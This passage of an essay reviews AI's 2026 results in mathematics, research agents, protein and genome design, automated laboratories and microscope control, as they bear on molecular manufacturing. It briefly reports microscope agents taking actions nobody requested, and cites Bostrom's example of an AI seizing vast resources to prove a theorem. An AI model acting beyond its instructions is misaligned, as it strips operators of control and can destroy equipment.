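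Repeated attempts helped with some problems but not with most. Astra solved two of the five conjectures every time it tried them, and two others only once in three attempts. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a different, unreleased OpenAI model. The rapid rise from 2 to 17 is progress on the problems, but it doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the 17 were not all solved under the same budget.

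### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems or groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the success rate is about 9 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, or lower, because some proofs may be wrong.

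Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

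Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A correct proof that nobody can follow still settles its question but gives other mathematicians little to build on. An incomprehensible design for a machine would be worse, because engineers couldn't tell what to change when a part failed.

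### The results of November 2026

In the most famous result, announced on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step.

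Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He admits that he doesn't yet fully understand Claude's part of the argument.

People also have to check that the statement at the top of a Lean file is the problem they meant to solve. In late November, Hindustan Times knew of no outsider who had reported doing this for the Riemann proof, although James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was correct. A similar problem arose with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written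 paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and turned the solar system into computronium to get enough computing power. Alpöge and Claude evidently proved it with much less. Yudkowsky still regards the proof as a warning, because people had named this problem in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. But Bostrom's example was about an AI pursuing a harmless goal without restraint, and he was not estimating how much computing the proof would take.

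Another result could eventually help with molecular design. On 24 November, OpenAI published a claimed proof that the best possible method of multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes a number of steps that grows as n²·²⁵, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). In chemistry, the running time of density functional theory calculations also grows as the cube of the number of electrons, largely because of operations on such grids. If the new method could replace all of these operations, a calculation with ten times as many electrons would take about 180 times as much computing instead of 1,000 times.

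That saving may never appear in practice. A method that is faster on enormous grids can be slower at every size people use, and the practical value will depend on how efficiently the method runs on real hardware. A faster calculation would also contain the same approximations, so the predicted reactions would be no more accurate.

### Research without an answer key

AI research is closer to engineering than pure mathematics is, but its experiments still run on computers and take hours instead of months. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could answer a research question when no program could grade the answer. They obtained two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and the original authors reviewed what it wrote.

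The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and an additional budget for computing. They did all the engineering without help, including searching the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

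The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents also submitted drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to start again, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. Adding caveats won't get a flawed mathematical proof past the proof checker Lean, but a research agent can keep softening its claims until they are true and no longer worth publishing.

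This is a small study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, but they have not tested Astra. Better training could fix some of the faults. It shouldn't be hard to teach an agent to use its whole budget, but teaching it when to abandon a research idea is harder, since it may take months to find out whether the decision was right.

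### Proteins, genomes and laboratory hands

Developers can also train a model on the sequences of proteins or genomes, where it predicts missing or subsequent amino acids or nucleotides the way a language model predicts words. These sequences record molecules that worked well enough for the organisms that carried them to survive. Because evolution produced them, human ability doesn't limit what such a model can learn.

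ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, designed a fluorescent protein that shared only 58 per cent of its sequence with the nearest known one, and the new protein glowed when the researchers made it. In 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a family of DNA models called Evo to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

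A success rate of 5 per cent was good enough because the team could test the designs easily, by putting them into bacteria and seeing which cultures died. Evo had also learned from millions of natural genomes, and the team trained it further on close relatives of the virus it was to redesign. The parts of a dry nanofactory would not multiply by themselves, so they could not be tested this way, and there is no archive of them to learn from. The results therefore support the soft, biological route to APM much more than the direct one.

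The most publicised claim of an AI discovery in biology is under dispute. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is about credit and may not affect how interesting the enzymes are. If the group is right, the case is weak evidence that Claude can find something in nature that no person had noticed.

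In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether a chatbot can teach laboratory skills. It asked 153 novices to carry out a series of tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Of the people with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

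The trial shows that the models of the time did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is also weak evidence about experts, who already have the manual skill and might gain more from advice, and about AIs that control laboratory equipment themselves. A system designing a nanofactory would more likely advise experts or control the equipment itself.

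### AI-run laboratories and microscopes

Robots can already carry out a language model's instructions. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and ran a well-known type of reaction that joins carbon atoms. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. GPT-5 proposed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. The companies said that after testing more than 36,000 mixtures, they had cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent.

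This experiment suited an AI because the laboratory could test many mixtures at once and measure how much protein each one produced. The model was improving a known recipe, which is much easier than inventing a new process.

In 2023, the developers of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that the laboratory's software had misidentified many of the products and that none was a new material.

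The closest work to APM uses reinforcement learning without a language model. In 2020 researchers in Jülich and Berlin trained a program to guide a scanning probe microscope as it peeled single molecules out of a layer on silver. The program learned by trial and error to find paths along which the tip didn't lose its grip on the molecule. In 2022 a team at Aalto University in Finland used a similar method to slide silver atoms across a silver surface and arrange them in a pattern.

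Both experiments show that a program can learn to move atoms and molecules without a complete theory of how the tip behaves. But the silver atoms slid over the surface, and the molecules separated from their neighbours without forming a new strong bond. CBN's operators have to form such bonds at chosen places. No one seems to have published an experiment in which an AI system performed mechanosynthesis on its own.

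Language models have operated simpler microscopes. In 2025 a team led by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi tested agents on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by scanning it with a fine tip. The agents could do routine work, but they sometimes took actions nobody had requested. In an experiment that relies on a single prepared tip, one such action could destroy the tip.

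### From proofs to machines

A proof from stated assumptions doesn't show that a machine will work, because that depends on whether the assumptions about its materials are true. In October 2026, OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. Even if the proof is right, many physicists will carry on as before, because the theory's predictions already match their measurements. Similarly, a correct proof about the equations of chemistry would not show which reactions work on a crowded diamond surface.

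Slow feedback makes a search much longer. An agent that needs 10,000 failed attempts to find something that works would finish in about 28 hours if each check took ten seconds, but in about 27 years if each check were a day-long experiment on one instrument.

Unreliable tests can be an even greater obstacle. Suppose one design in 1,000 works, and a laboratory test always recognises a working design but also passes 5 per cent of the bad ones. About 51 designs would pass, and only one of them would work. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so a mathematician can let an AI generate any number of bad ones, but an engineer with an imperfect test would soon have a long list of false successes, which would grow as the AI produced more designs.

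Some people expect AI's success to extend quickly to laboratory work, with good reason. Agents already do the engineering that supports experiments, and automated laboratories can give some experiments a numerical score. The first steps of APM are also easier to score than the research that Kirgis and colleagues studied. CBN's microscope takes a picture after every approach, so a program could check within minutes whether a carbon pair had moved. A system that practised on many microscopes might improve as quickly as models did in mathematics, and its results would provide the experimental data that chemists' simulations lack.

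Others expect a lasting gap wherever feedback is slow. OpenAI acknowledges that turning a correct idea into a product or treatment can take years. An agent that abandons a good idea after one weak test would do badly in a field where most first tests fail for trivial reasons, such as a dirty surface. *Understanding AI* suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

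The evidence best supports the optimistic view for tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as designing proteins, choosing reactions for a single molecular tool and designing reversible circuits that engineers can simulate. The other view is more convincing for a self-sufficient nanofactory or an automated industry on Mercury, where a design can pass every early test and fail years later. Running many experiments in parallel would help, but not with faults that appear only when thousands of parts work together.

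A good test of the two views would be to give an AI system control of a microscope like CBN's and ask it to find a reliable reaction that no one had designed, or a way to recharge a used tool. An outside laboratory could then repeat the result. This would be far easier than building a nanofactory, but unlike a proof, it would require the system to discover something about matter that was not in its training data.
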